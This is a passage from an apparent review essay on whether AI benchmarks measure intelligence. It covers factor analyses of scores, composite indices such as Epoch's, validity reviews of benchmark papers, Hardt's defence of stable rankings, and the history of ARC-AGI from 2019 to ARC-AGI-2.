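Developers seldom publish parameter counts for the leading models, so Zhu used release dates instead. The main analysis covers 96 configurations with complete scores on 12 benchmarks. A configuration is a model at a particular reasoning setting, so one model can appear several times. The average correlation was 0.79. Release date accounted for about half of the variation in the first factor, and removing the effect of date lowered the factor's share of the common variance by 14.9 percentage points, from 74.5% to about 60%. Zhu had predicted a drop of at least 15 points before seeing the data, and the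 paper reports that this prediction failed. Zhu points out that the adjustment also removes real progress, because later models are better.

Krakauer examined how the factor changed over time on four benchmarks. The first component's share of the variance rose from 79% in 2019–2023 to 92% in the following year, then fell to 80%, and to 64% after September 2024, when models specialized in reasoning appeared. Krakauer suggests that models were becoming more specialized. However, the four periods contain only three, eight, seven and four models, and Krakauer acknowledges that the last result cannot be confirmed statistically. Saturation could also produce such a drop, since scores all close to the maximum have little variation left to correlate.

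### IntelliBench and circular validation

Sühr and colleagues illustrate a common mistake with a hypothetical benchmark called IntelliBench. Its makers collect multiple-choice questions that are hard even for human experts and say that the benchmark measures general artificial intelligence. As evidence, they show that models that score high on other benchmarks also score high on IntelliBench.

This reasoning is circular if nobody has shown that the other benchmarks measure intelligence. If they measure how much compute went into training, a strong correlation with them would suggest that IntelliBench measures compute too, which would count against its makers' claim. The makers could define machine intelligence as training compute, but Sühr and colleagues reject this as misleading because people expect "intelligence" to mean much more.

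All the benchmark pairs in Zhu's data were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.79. A new benchmark would therefore probably correlate with the existing ones whatever it was meant to measure, and its makers could predict this with almost no risk of being wrong. It would be more informative to predict something that compute alone would not produce, such as that among models with the same training compute, those with higher IntelliBench scores will learn an unfamiliar game faster.

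### Tests built on a theory of human abilities

Other researchers start from a theory of intelligence and choose tests to fit it. They usually use the Cattell-Horn-Carroll model, named after three psychologists. It arranges human abilities in a hierarchy, with general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as fluid reasoning and acquired knowledge in the middle, and narrow skills at the bottom. John Carroll based his part of the model on a survey of many earlier factor studies.

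*M3GIA* (2024) is a benchmark of "general intelligence ability" for models that process both text and images. It tests five of the broad abilities: fluid reasoning, acquired knowledge, visual processing, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. The questions are in six languages, and people answered them too. The best model reached the lower end of the human range in English but did clearly worse in the other five languages. A psychologist would not attribute a person's low score to low intelligence if the test was in a language the person knew badly, and the same caution should apply to a model.

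*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) builds its definition on the same theory. An AI counts as AGI if its mental abilities are at least as broad and as strong as those of an adult with a good education. The definition divides this into ten abilities and gives each of them 10% of the total:

- general knowledge
- reading and writing
- mathematics
- on-the-spot reasoning
- working memory
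- storing long-term memories
- retrieving long-term memories
- visual processing
- auditory processing
- speed

By this measure, GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. Both scored zero for storing long-term memories because they could not keep learning from experience. The measure has an advantage over exam-style benchmarks, which would not have revealed this gap.

The total is harder to defend. Equal weights are a reasonable way to reward breadth, but no evidence shows that the ten abilities contribute equally to general intelligence. The total also depends on the kind of average used. Under the harmonic mean that Kazemi and colleagues used for BIG-Bench Extra Hard, a zero in one ability would reduce GPT-5's total to almost zero. *A Definition of AGI* warns that a system could score 90% and still have a kind of amnesia. A score of 57% therefore does not mean that GPT-5 was 57% of the way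 to AGI in time, effort or usefulness.

Both tests also depend on the human list of abilities being a sensible way to divide up an AI's. Ilić and Gignac tested this by sorting their 12 tests into four of the broad abilities, with a general factor above them, and fitting that structure to the scores of the 591 models. Two of the abilities came out with negative variances, which is impossible. The scores did fit a structure with the general factor and one additional factor that combined knowledge with reading and writing. The problem may lie partly in the tests, since those for fluid reasoning were mediocre and some tests contained only a few dozen questions. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that models' abilities divide up in the same way as people's.

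The list of human abilities is well researched, so it can still be useful as a checklist for testing whether an AI can do what an educated adult can do. A checklist doesn't require the abilities to be related in the same way in models as in people, but a general intelligence score does, because it relies on a theory about how the abilities fit together.

### Two indices of leading models

The Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a weighted average of benchmark scores, is one of two composite indices that are now among the most quoted summaries of AI progress. Artificial Analysis tests all the models itself with the same harness, which makes the scores easier to compare than companies' own figures. Version 4.0, from January 2026, combined ten benchmarks, including GPQA and Humanity's Last Exam, in four equally weighted categories: agents, coding, scientific reasoning and general. The company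 sometimes changes the benchmarks, so scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

The research group Epoch AI calculates its Epoch Capabilities Index differently. The method comes from Ho and colleagues (2025), who, as Zhu reports, put 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. It estimates a capability *C* for each model, together with a difficulty *D* and a slope *a* for each benchmark, so that the expected score is as close as possible to the real one:

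expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−*a*(*C* − *D*)))

If a model's capability equals the benchmark's difficulty, the expected score is 50%. With a slope of 0.1, a model 10 points above the difficulty should score about 73%, and a model 20 points above it about 88%. The method can compare two models that have no benchmark in common, as long as other models' scores link the benchmarks used to test them. This is useful because researchers seldom test old and new models on the same benchmarks.

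Epoch set the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet a score of 130 and GPT-5 a score of 150. The scores are unrelated to the IQ scale, although they look like very high IQs. The zero point is also arbitrary, so a model that scores 150 is not necessarily 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

Epoch's term "capabilities" is more modest than "intelligence" and fits the evidence better. Even so, the equation assumes that one number per AI model is enough to predict its scores on every benchmark. Sühr and colleagues distinguish between reflective and formative models. In a *reflective* model, a trait causes the scores, as anxiety might cause sweaty palms. In a *formative* model, the number is calculated from the scores and does not cause them, just as a price index is calculated from the prices of bread and rent and does not cause them to rise.

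The Artificial Analysis index is easiest to defend as a formative measure, a summary of ten benchmarks that someone considered important. The word "intelligence" suggests a reflective measure. Epoch's equation has the form of a reflective model, since capability determines the expected scores, but a good fit would not prove that a single ability produces them. Scores from tests that worked as Thomson imagined could fit the equation just as well.

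### The case for a single number

An index can be useful even if no single ability lies behind it. Each benchmark has its own quirks, such as wrong answers in the key or an unusual format, and these partly cancel out in an average. If ten tests all correlate 0.7 with one another, the formula from Ilić's case predicts that their average will correlate about 0.96 with the average of ten similar tests. The average is therefore a far more reliable guide than any one test to roughly which models are best.

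Indices also predict results on tests they do not include. Kearns describes 2024 work in which Ruan and colleagues summarized the scores of 77 models with three components, then used weaker models to predict how stronger ones would do on complex tasks. These predictions were more accurate than those based on compute or parameter count.

Kearns ran a similar comparison, leaving out each of the 19 tasks in turn and using the models with the lowest 80% of scores on that task to predict the scores of the top 20%. The average squared error was 3.56 for predictions from parameter count alone, 1.47 for principal components and 1.16 for Kearns's own model. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant, but both predicted far better than parameter count. The benchmark scores evidently contain useful information that parameter count does not.

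Zhu asked how much a single index leaves out. Four of the 12 benchmarks try to imitate paid professional work or the use of tools over many steps. They correlated with the academic benchmarks almost as strongly as with each other, and they did not form a separate factor. In the linear models, which predicted best, three factors predicted the work-related benchmarks better than one, but the average squared error fell by only 0.037, on a scale where each benchmark has a variance of 1. In another family of prediction models, one factor predicted them better than three.

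For a buyer, this is good evidence that a model with a high index will probably also do well on a new benchmark of office work. It is weaker evidence about office work itself, because Zhu predicted benchmark scores and had no data on results in real companies. It is also little help in choosing between two leading models with almost the same index, because a difference in one skill may matter more than the average. The predictions depend on correlations among existing models, so if developers begin to build more specialized ones, the correlations will weaken and the index will be less useful to buyers.

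## Studies of whether benchmarks measure what they say, 2025–2026

Averaging scores from many benchmarks reduces the effect of each one's quirks, but it can't show what any of them measures. Since 2025, several groups of researchers have tried to find out, some by reviewing large numbers of benchmark papers and others by testing models.

### How 445 papers supported their claims

Andrew Bean of the University of Oxford led the largest study, *Measuring what Matters*, with a team of 29 expert reviewers. They started from 46,114 papers published at six leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. A search of titles and abstracts for "benchmark" together with "LLM" (large language model) or "language model" narrowed these to 2,189. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model, screened those for relevance and left 522. The experts read these and kept 445, each of which introduced a new benchmark or substantially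 changed an old one.

One expert answered a standard list of questions about each paper, and a second expert also reviewed 46 of the papers to check consistency. Their agreement averaged 0.52, where 0 is the agreement expected from random answers and 1 is perfect agreement. On a yes/no question, this means the two reviewers gave the same answer about 76% of the time, so the percentages below are approximate.

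| Finding | Share of the 445 papers |
|---|---|
| No definition of what the benchmark measures | 21.8% |
| A definition, but a contested one | about 37% |
| Some items reused from other benchmarks | 42.6% |
| Some items chosen because they were easily available | 39.3% |
| No uncertainty estimate or statistical test | 84.0% |
| No evidence or argument for validity | 46.6% |

The paper's 47.8% figure for contested definitions covers only the papers that gave a definition. Its figures for reuse conflict. The results section gives 42.6% for reused benchmark data and 38.2% for human exams and other existing sources, but the recommendations give 38.2% for benchmarks and exams combined.

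A contested definition isn't necessarily a mistake. There is no agreed definition of "harmlessness", for example, so any test of it has to use one that some people will dispute. Test questions chosen for convenience are a more practical problem. AIME, a mathematics contest, doesn't allow calculators, so its problems use numbers that keep the arithmetic easy. A model's AIME score is therefore a poor guide to how it handles large numbers.

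The reviewers judged validity leniently. A paper could pass merely by suggesting that its design captured users' intentions better than earlier designs. Only 35.2% of papers compared their benchmark with others of the same kind, the first step in establishing convergent validity.

The team behind *Measuring what Matters* wrote on its Oxford web page that "most benchmarks don't measure what matters". The review can't support that claim, because the reviewers recorded the evidence given in the papers and did not test the benchmarks. A benchmark may be good even if its makers never defended it. The sample also leaves out benchmarks that companies release without a conference paper, and it counts a famous benchmark the same as one that nobody uses.

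The team's eight recommendations are mostly ordinary scientific practice:

- Define what the benchmark measures, including what it leaves out.
- Measure only that, for example by checking that a strict answer format isn't causing the failures.
- Choose items that represent the whole task.
- State the limits of any reused data.
- Prepare for test questions to leak into training data.
- Use statistics to compare models.
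- Analyse the errors.
- Argue for the benchmark's validity.

Bean, Hafner and colleagues, in *When high scores don’t mean high intelligence*, a newspaper-style summary of the review, quote an academic who called these "well-known practices for writing a valid scientific paper". They add that measurement has become harder because researchers used to test how well a system recognized handwritten digits and now test things like "reasoning". Reasoning was the most common subject of the benchmarks reviewed, at 18.5%.

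As an example, the team applied the recommendations to GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They judged it generally valid as a test of grade-school mathematics, although its makers had not analysed the errors. Leaked questions have probably inflated the scores. *Benchmark Tests Are Meaningless*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes a comparison in which several models scored up to 10 percent higher on GSM8K than on new problems of the same kind. The team was more doubtful about treating the math problems as a test of "logical reasoning", which GSM8K's makers had also mentioned.

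### Do commonsense scores predict anything else?

One way to check whether a benchmark measures what its name claims is to see whether models that score well on it also do well on other tasks that need the same ability. Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, did this for four popular tests of common sense. WinoGrande tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to, and HellaSwag tests whether it can pick the plausible continuation of an everyday scene. Social IQA covers people's motives and reactions, and Physical IQA covers how to use objects.

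They ran 23 open models from six families on these benchmarks and on eight outside tasks. In one task, False Beliefs, the model must track what a character wrongly believes. In another, TRIP, it must follow physical changes through a story. Others deal with sarcasm, indirect requests and what speakers imply. Three more benchmarks, covering grammar, science, and mathematics and logic, served as controls for general capability.

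The commonsense scores predicted little beyond performance on False Beliefs and TRIP. They had some connection with performance on sarcasm, but it was less consistent. Several other tasks showed no reliable positive correlation with the scores, and some correlations for implied meaning were negative. On average, a model's rank differed by six places between a commonsense benchmark and an outside task. With a random outside ranking of the 23 models, the average difference would have been about 7.7 places, so the benchmarks were not much help in choosing a model for these tasks.

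Commonsense scores helped predict accuracy on the two tasks that did work, False Beliefs and TRIP. Gevers and Daelemans fitted a formula to five of the model families and used it to predict accuracy in the sixth. They scored the predictions by R², where 1 is perfect and 0 is no better than always guessing the average. With only model size and the control scores, R² was about −0.28 for False Beliefs and 0.04 for TRIP. Adding commonsense scores raised it to 0.48 and 0.45, although these are the best results from several versions of the formula.

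It is less clear that common sense explains this. None of the correlations remained statistically significant after adjusting for model size, model family and the control scores, but with 23 models and so many adjustments, a real connection could easily go undetected.

The evidence against the narrower labels is stronger. Across all the pairs, benchmarks correlated *less* with tasks from their own domain than with tasks from other domains. If Social IQA measures social reasoning, it should predict social tasks better than physical ones. A buyer who used its scores to choose a model for work with people would have been relying mainly on the benchmark's name.

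Using existing cleaned or reworded versions of the four benchmarks didn't improve the predictions either. These versions mostly ranked the models as the originals did. The exception was WinoWhat, a rewording of WinoGrande that Gevers and Daelemans had helped to create, and it made the predictions worse. Its correlation with False Beliefs was 0.35, compared with 0.88 for WinoGrande.

Gevers and Daelemans removed ambiguous items from the outside tasks, which left some of them very small. One task about speakers' emotions had only 31 items, so a score near 50% could be off by more than 17 points either way. Noise that large weakens any correlation, so a few of the failed predictions may be due to the outside tasks. The models are also old for late 2026, with Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 among the newest. All the tests were multiple-choice, and a model's answer was the option to which it assigned the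 highest probability, so the study did not test written answers or real work.

### What evidence a claim needs

A benchmark that fails to support one claim may still support a narrower one, so Salaudeen and colleagues start from the claim. They ask whether it concerns something directly measurable, such as accuracy on a textbook's exercises, or a construct, such as reasoning, and then whether the benchmark measured that same thing. If it didn't, they ask whether the score predicts that thing directly or only through an intermediate ability. The answers determine which evidence matters most.

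They apply this to GPQA, the set of difficult science questions. Suppose a company claims only that its model can answer multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. GPQA measures this directly, so the company needs to show that the questions cover the three subjects and that the result holds for other questions and formats. Experts wrote the questions, which helps with coverage, but some topics may be missing. GPQA's makers did not compare it with other multiple-choice science tests.

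If a company claims that its model can answer scientific questions in general, it also needs criterion validity, evidence that GPQA scores predict that broader ability. Salaudeen and colleagues count the gap between human experts and AI models as partial support, but only while models score below experts. They would prefer to test whether models with high GPQA scores also do well on real graduate exams.

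A claim about medical diagnosis is harder to support. If nobody has compared GPQA scores with diagnoses, the company has to argue that GPQA measures scientific reasoning, that medical reasoning is closely related, and that medical reasoning leads to correct diagnoses. Any of these steps could fail, and testing the model on diagnosis would be far simpler. The paper's method makes this clear before anyone builds the longer argument.

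The claim that the model has general reasoning ability needs all of this and construct validity too. GPQA tried to separate reasoning from looking things up by testing people who could use Google, but the time limit may have made the test harder for them in ways unrelated to reasoning. Salaudeen and colleagues also consider what would happen if people acted on the score. An employer who took it as proof of broad reasoning might replace staff with a system that is good only at structured questions.

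The method does not specify how strong a correlation has to be, and Salaudeen and colleagues call their own ratings of GPQA subjective. The method works best for finding the broadest claim that the existing evidence supports. For GPQA, that is a claim about how well a model answers difficult science questions, which is still useful to know.

For claims about constructs, Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, goes further. Freiesleben, a philosopher of science, wants researchers to write down the web of expected relations, Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network, before they write any questions. The proposal has four steps, with reasoning as the example:

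1. Define reasoning by its parts, such as continuing sequences and solving logical syllogisms, and by its relations to other abilities. In people, for instance, it should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
2. Build a benchmark for each part. An item might ask for the next number in 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13. Two independent benchmarks of sequence continuation should agree with each other.
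3. Combine the parts into a reasoning score, test many models, and check whether the predicted relations appear.
4. If they don't, revise the benchmarks or the network.

Freiesleben prefers this to two other theories of validity. Under the psychologist Denny Borsboom's causal theory, a test is valid only if the ability it is meant to measure exists and differences in that ability cause differences in scores. This is hard to establish for language models, because researchers have so far traced mainly narrow behaviours to particular parts of a network. Samuel Messick and Michael Kane focused instead on whether the evidence justifies a particular use of a score. Freiesleben thinks this gives too little guidance on what "reasoning" means.

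The network in the example comes from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities. Freiesleben admits that it may not fit language models, but argues that researchers should start with the human sense of "reasoning" because people will understand the word that way anyway. That is a good reason to choose the human meaning, but it doesn't make the predictions more likely to be true of AI. When Ilić and Gignac tried to fit much the same theory to models' scores, they got impossible results.

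AI benchmark scores tend to rise together, as in Zhu's data, so a reasoning benchmark will probably correlate with one for emotional intelligence as well as one for working memory, contrary to the example's prediction. Freiesleben would usually suspect the benchmarks first when theory and data conflict, but here the theory seems just as likely to be wrong, because training on more data could improve both reasoning and emotional intelligence.

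Even so, stating predictions in advance would improve these studies. Gevers and Daelemans did this on a small scale, predicting that social benchmarks would be best at predicting social tasks, and they learned something when the prediction failed. Such tests are also much easier to run on models than on people, who rarely agree to take dozens of exams.

### Generality instead of intelligence

In *On the Measure of a Model*, Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025) propose replacing "intelligence" with "generality", which they define as a model's average performance over a range of tasks. They argue that talk of intelligence adds two unnecessary assumptions: that some fixed set of tasks will always represent intelligence, and that intelligence is a real property that explains good performance.

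They illustrate this with three engineers who build robots to play handball, badminton and polo. One trains for all three sports and succeeds. Another assumes that handball and badminton are enough, and builds a robot that fails at polo. A third looks for a general "athletic intelligence" but can't find one that fits the sports' conflicting demands. The example is a little too convenient, since they stipulate that no general athletic ability exists, but it shows that someone can aim for breadth without believing in a general ability.

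The paper's evidence that intelligence tests fail in practice is thin. It plots models' scores on ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles, beside their scores on LMArena, a site where people vote for the better of two answers. The models rank differently on the two, but the paper gives no correlation. People's preferences are also a strange standard for a puzzle test, because voters may like an answer for its tone.

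The mathematical argument is better. If a tester draws *n* independent tasks at random and averages the results, the uncertainty shrinks by a factor of about √*n*, so 25 tasks leave about a fifth of the uncertainty of one. But this requires a defined population of tasks, with a probability of drawing each one, and such a population is even harder to define than a population of questions. The tester therefore still has to decide how to weight chemistry against law, whatever the total is called.

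Dhar and colleagues also offer a second measure, based on how a model's success rate *ψ*(*h*) falls as the difficulty *h* of the tasks rises:

*S*² = ∫ (*h* − *h̄*)² *ψ*(*h*) d*h*, and generality = 1/*S*

Here *h̄* is the average difficulty of the tasks the model solves, so *S* measures how widely its successes are spread. The idea is that a general model should solve easy tasks reliably before it starts to fail, rather than succeeding at scattered difficulties. But the formula also penalizes capable models. For a model that solves everything up to difficulty *H* and nothing beyond it, *S*² is *H*³/12. A model that stops at difficulty 4 is therefore rated one-eighth as general as one that stops at difficulty 1. The measure might be useful beside a separate figure for capability, but most people would not call it generality.

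The word "generality" is still an improvement, because it invites an obvious question: general over which tasks? "Intelligence" makes that question easier to skip.

### Prestige and power

*The Benchmark Trap* (Branford and Kraft, 2026) argues that researchers keep making the same claims, despite their well-known problems, because the claims are rewarded. A lab that tops a well-known benchmark gets citations, customers and trust, and would gain nothing from a more careful name for the benchmark. As competitive models become more expensive, these rewards go increasingly to a few rich companies.

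They draw on the political philosopher Iris Marion Young, who described five "faces of oppression", and argue that benchmarking involves four of them: exploitation, marginalization, powerlessness and cultural imperialism. The people who write and label test items often do so for low and unstable pay. One study found that elite Western institutions had created most of the popular question-answering benchmarks it examined, and that several of the datasets contained too many questions about men and Western places. Smaller labs and researchers elsewhere have to compete on those tests. Young's idea of structural injustice fits this well, because the harm can occur without anyone behaving badly, since each lab has a good reason to report scores on the same tests as everyone else.

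Some of their examples do involve bad behaviour. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, said that the results for its Llama 4 models "were fudged a little bit", because the team had used different models for different benchmarks. OpenAI funded FrontierMath, Epoch AI's difficult mathematics benchmark, and neither organization disclosed the funding until OpenAI announced strong results on it. OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems.

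Branford and Kraft overreach when they write that conduct like the FrontierMath arrangement "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". The arrangement was a reason to distrust one company's score until someone else checked it. They also conclude from the review of 445 papers that many benchmarks are "largely useless", but the review found missing arguments, which is a lesser fault. They criticize Humanity's Last Exam for exaggerating what a high score would mean, but omit that its makers said a high score would not by itself suggest AGI.

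Their account of incentives is more convincing. It implies that the eight recommendations, as a checklist, help researchers who already want to make modest claims but don't give others a reason to make them.

### Rankings that survive when scores don't

The best-known defence of benchmarks, *The Emerging Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Hardt, 2025), opens with the critics' charges, including gaming and misleading comparisons between people and machines. In an essay about the book for the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, Hardt adds bias, badly treated workers and the advantage to big companies, and concedes, "All of this is true." Researchers also broke the basic statistical rule that a test set should stay locked away, by putting test sets on the internet and using them thousands of times. Yet the field made enormous progress by competing on them.

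Hardt argues that benchmarks rank models well even when the scores themselves mean little. A bathroom scale that reads five kilos too high still shows which of two people weighs more.

The main evidence comes from Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*. They made a new test set for ImageNet by repeating the original procedure as closely as they could. They took photographs from the same website and the same period, and gave paid workers the same instructions for checking the labels. Then they tested a decade's worth of models on 10,000 new images. Accuracy fell by 11 to 14 points, and the best model dropped from 82.9% to 72.2%. But the order of the models hardly changed, and a straight line described the relation well:

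new accuracy = 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

By this formula, models that scored 70% and 80% on the original images would score about 57.5% and 68.6% on the new ones, widening the gap between them from 10 percentage points to about 11.

The newest models' scores fell slightly less than those of older models, which is evidence against the suspicion that researchers had tuned their models to the old test images. Such tuning should have made the newest models' scores fall the most, because they came after the most tuning. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were a little harder. They could almost exactly restore the old scores by keeping only the easiest of the candidate images, and small choices about which images to include had changed scores by about as much as five years of progress.

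Similar results followed elsewhere. *AI Competitions Provide the Gold Standard for Empirical Rigor in GenAI Evaluation* (2025) reports that public leaderboards on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests, closely matched the rankings on hidden data, even with thousands of teams competing. The researchers were "deeply surprised" that heavy reuse of test sets had done so little damage. Hardt also cites ImageNot, a dataset of noisy web images designed to resemble ImageNet only in size. When the main ImageNet-era designs were trained on it from scratch, they ranked in the same order as on ImageNet.

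The defence holds for image classifiers, but only for clear differences in score. The models in first and fourth place on the original ImageNet test were 0.4 points apart, and they tied at 72.2% on the new images.

Stable model rankings don't support claims about human-level performance, however, because a comparison with people depends on the model's exact score, which doesn't carry over to the new images. If people scored 80% on both the old and the new images, the best model would beat them on the old set and lose to them on the new one, even though its rank among the models had barely changed.

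The defence is also weaker for language models, as Hardt admits. Nobody outside the companies knows what the models have trained on, so one may do better because it has seen more questions like those in the test. Benchmarks that average ranks across tasks have another problem, because adding weaker models can change which model leads. Suppose model A beats model B on two tasks and loses on a third, which gives A the better average rank, 1.33 against 1.67. Now add two weaker models that come last on the first two tasks but land between B and A on the third. A's average rank becomes 2 and B's stays at 1.67, so B takes the lead.

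Zhang, Dominguez-Olmedo and Hardt (2026), in *Train-before-Test Harmonizes Language Model Rankings*, measured how closely model rankings match across language benchmarks. They tested 61 models on 24 benchmarks and compared the rankings using Kendall's *τ*, which is 1 for identical rankings and 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.52, which means that two benchmarks put a typical pair of models in the same order about 76% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. Even the two mathematics benchmarks had a *τ* of only 0.55. A ranking on one benchmark therefore gives useful information about the ranking on another, but these rankings are far less stable than ImageNet's.

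They then trained every model on each benchmark's own training examples before testing it, so that all the models had the same preparation. The average *τ* rose to 0.76, which means that two benchmarks put about 88% of pairs of models in the same order. Agreement improved for 274 of the 276 pairs of benchmarks. Much of the earlier disagreement had evidently come from differences in preparation.

This is good support for a changed version of Hardt's defence. The new rankings show which model has the most potential after further training. That helps a developer who plans to adapt a model, but someone who will use it as released needs the rankings of models as released, which are less consistent. The models tested had at most 14 billion parameters, and outsiders usually can't retrain the leading commercial models in this way.

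The more closely benchmarks agree in how they rank models, the harder it is to defend their names. After the extra training, the language-understanding benchmarks agreed with one another at 0.75, about as closely as they agreed with the commonsense benchmarks (0.75) and the question-answering benchmarks (0.76). Mathematics may be an exception, at 0.84 within the category and 0.72 with language understanding, but the higher figure comes from a single pair of benchmarks. Zhang and colleagues found that one factor, which they called "model potential", accounted for 86% of the variation in scores. A developer can use any of these benchmarks to find the model with the most potential, and it makes little difference for that purpose whether the benchmark is named for understanding or common sense.

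## From the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus to ARC-AGI, 2019–2026

### Intelligence as efficient learning

Freiesleben wants researchers to write down a theory of an ability before they write any questions. François Chollet, then at Google, did roughly this for a set of colored-grid puzzles that later became the best-known test with AGI in its name. *On the Measure of Intelligence* (Chollet, 2019) devotes more than forty pages to an argument about what intelligence is before introducing the puzzles.

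The argument builds on the difference that Deep Blue had exposed: people need a general ability to learn before they can play chess well, and a program doesn't. Developers can "buy" as much skill as they like with hand-written rules or millions of practice games, so Chollet thought the better question was how little help a system needs to acquire a new skill. In simplified form, each task adds this amount to a system's intelligence:

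(skill × generalization difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it gets during training. Chollet expresses both relative to the length of the shortest program that solves the task. Generalization difficulty is the fraction of that program a system would still have to work out if it had only its initial knowledge and the simplest program that fits the training examples.

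Chollet illustrates generalization with labelled points on a line, showing that the shortest rule that fits past examples can fail on the next one. A system is given −0.75, labelled false, and 0.15, labelled true. The shortest rule that fits is "true if the number is above zero", but the next point, −0.1, is also true. A longer program that stores the earlier points and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right.

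Suppose two systems reach a skill of 1 at a task of difficulty 0.6, and both start with priors of 0.1. The faster learner needs experience of 0.2, so its result is 0.6/0.3 = 2. The slower one needs 0.5, so its result is 0.6/0.6 = 1. By this definition, the faster learner is twice as intelligent at that task. The full formula averages over a chosen range of tasks and weights each by how much someone values it. The formula can guide the design of a test, but nobody can calculate it exactly, because no general method exists for finding the shortest program that solves a task.

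### The puzzles and the missing evidence

Chollet called the puzzles the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus, or ARC. It had 1,000 tasks, 200 of them secret. Each task gives a few pairs of input and output grids, and the solver has to find the rule that turns one into the other. In one puzzle, the rule is to count the different shapes and select the one that appears most often. After one pair, a solver might suspect that the rule is to select the largest shape, or the one nearest a corner. Further pairs can rule those guesses out. The solver then gets a new input and has to build the output, including its height and width, and a single wrong cell makes the answer wrong. Chollet allowed three tries.

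The puzzles use no language and assume only what psychologists think people know from birth or learn very early, such as how to count to about ten, what symmetry is, and that objects persist when something covers them. This makes ARC a fairer way to compare people and machines than a law exam.

However, an ARC score is just the percentage of tasks solved, so it leaves out the bottom half of the formula. A system that solves 80% after training on hundreds of thousands of similar puzzles gets the same score as one that solves 80% without having seen such a puzzle. Chollet tried to prevent this by choosing tasks that would be hard to produce in bulk, but researchers found ways to do it. *ARC Prize 2024* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) mentions a collection of 400,000 additional ARC-like tasks and a program that generates endless variants of the 400 training tasks.

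Chollet also listed requirements for a good intelligence benchmark, starting with validity. The makers should measure how success on the benchmark relates to success on a range of real-world tasks. One of the weaknesses the paper later lists for ARC is "Test validity is not established." Chollet proposed large studies of people and, once machines could solve the puzzles, studies of how useful those machines were elsewhere.

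Chollet was optimistic about ARC because people's scores on similar IQ tests predict their success at many kinds of mental work. But this assumes that what holds for people also holds for machines, an assumption he had rejected in the case of chess. He did call the claims for ARC "highly speculative" and compared them to Newell's disappointed hope that progress in chess would lead to broader abilities.

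The abstract made the bolder claim that ARC can measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence" and allows fair comparisons of general intelligence between AI systems and people. ARC's name was modest, but the paper made this claim for it from the beginning, and the reservation about validity came some fifty pages later.

### How ARC became ARC-AGI

By 2024 ARC had been renamed ARC-AGI, and Chollet and Mike Knoop had started ARC Prize, a competition with more than $1 million in prizes that later became a non-profit foundation. Chollet and colleagues explain the new name as a way to avoid confusion with other benchmarks. A well-known set of science questions was already called ARC, but any suffix would have distinguished the two. The founders chose one that described their ambition for the test rather than its contents, as "ARC-Grids" would have done.

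Later accounts used the new name for the 2019 benchmark. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI Series*, a page on the foundation's website, Chollet's paper introduced the "Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus for Artificial General Intelligence". The paper's own name for the benchmark did not include the last four words. Chollet and colleagues likewise describe the 2019 definition as one of AGI, although the paper presented it as a definition of intelligence. The website calls ARC-AGI the only AI benchmark that measures progress towards general intelligence. Elsewhere ARC Prize describes it as a benchmark that "measures general intelligence through skill acquisition efficiency". This is stronger than the 2019 wording, "can be used to measure", which was written when the evidence for validity was still to come.

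In April 2026 the foundation's technical report, *ARC-AGI-3*, gave the goal of the whole series as measuring the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI. The phrase, which ARC Prize used again in September, suggests that the score shows how much further AI has to go. But the designers look for tasks that are "Easy for Humans, Hard for AI", so each new version is likely to start with a wide gap, as SuperGLUE did. A low score at launch shows that they found tasks people could do and AI couldn't. Neither that score nor a high one a few months later shows how many other such tasks there are.

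### Five years of low scores, then o3

OpenAI's GPT-3 scored 0% on the public puzzles. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved about 20% with a program that tried a huge number of combinations of hand-written operations. By early 2024 the best score was about 33%, while two people who had tried the original secret puzzles scored 97% and 98%.

ARC Prize took these low scores as support for the theory. Its history of the competition calls the 20% score from 2020 "the first strong evidence" that Chollet's ideas were on the right track. Chollet and colleagues attributed the slow progress on ARC-AGI to a lack of progress towards AGI, and wrote that the generality of leading systems had been "roughly static" from 2020 to early 2024. Over roughly the same period, OpenAI's models went from 44% to 86% on MMLU and became useful for many more kinds of work. The claim that generality stood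 still holds only if ARC-AGI is taken as the measure of generality, which was the point in question.

The same report warns that high scores may not be evidence of broad generalization. All the 2020 entries combined would have solved 49% of the secret puzzles, so brute-force search was enough for almost half of a test that its maker had designed to require such generalization.

In December 2024 OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% within the competition's $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing. In a statement that Willison (2024) reproduced, Chollet called this a "surprising and important step-function increase in AI capabilities" and said o3 showed an ability to adapt to new tasks that earlier GPT models had lacked. ARC Prize presented the result with OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, at an OpenAI event. In *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub*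 (2024), ARC Prize told people to update "all intuition about AI capabilities".

The jump from GPT-4o's 5% was too large to dismiss, and reasoning models later did well in mathematics and programming. Still, the result was stronger evidence of skill than of efficient learning, because OpenAI had trained o3 on the public training puzzles, as the rules allowed, and the better score took 172 times as much computing.

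### ARC-AGI-2 and training to the test

ARC-AGI-2 followed in March 2025. It used the same kind of grids but required more steps of reasoning. People needed about five minutes for a typical task, compared with 30 seconds in the previous version. The 2025 competition required systems to run offline with little computing power, and the winner scored 24.03%, as Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) report in *ARC Prize 2025*.

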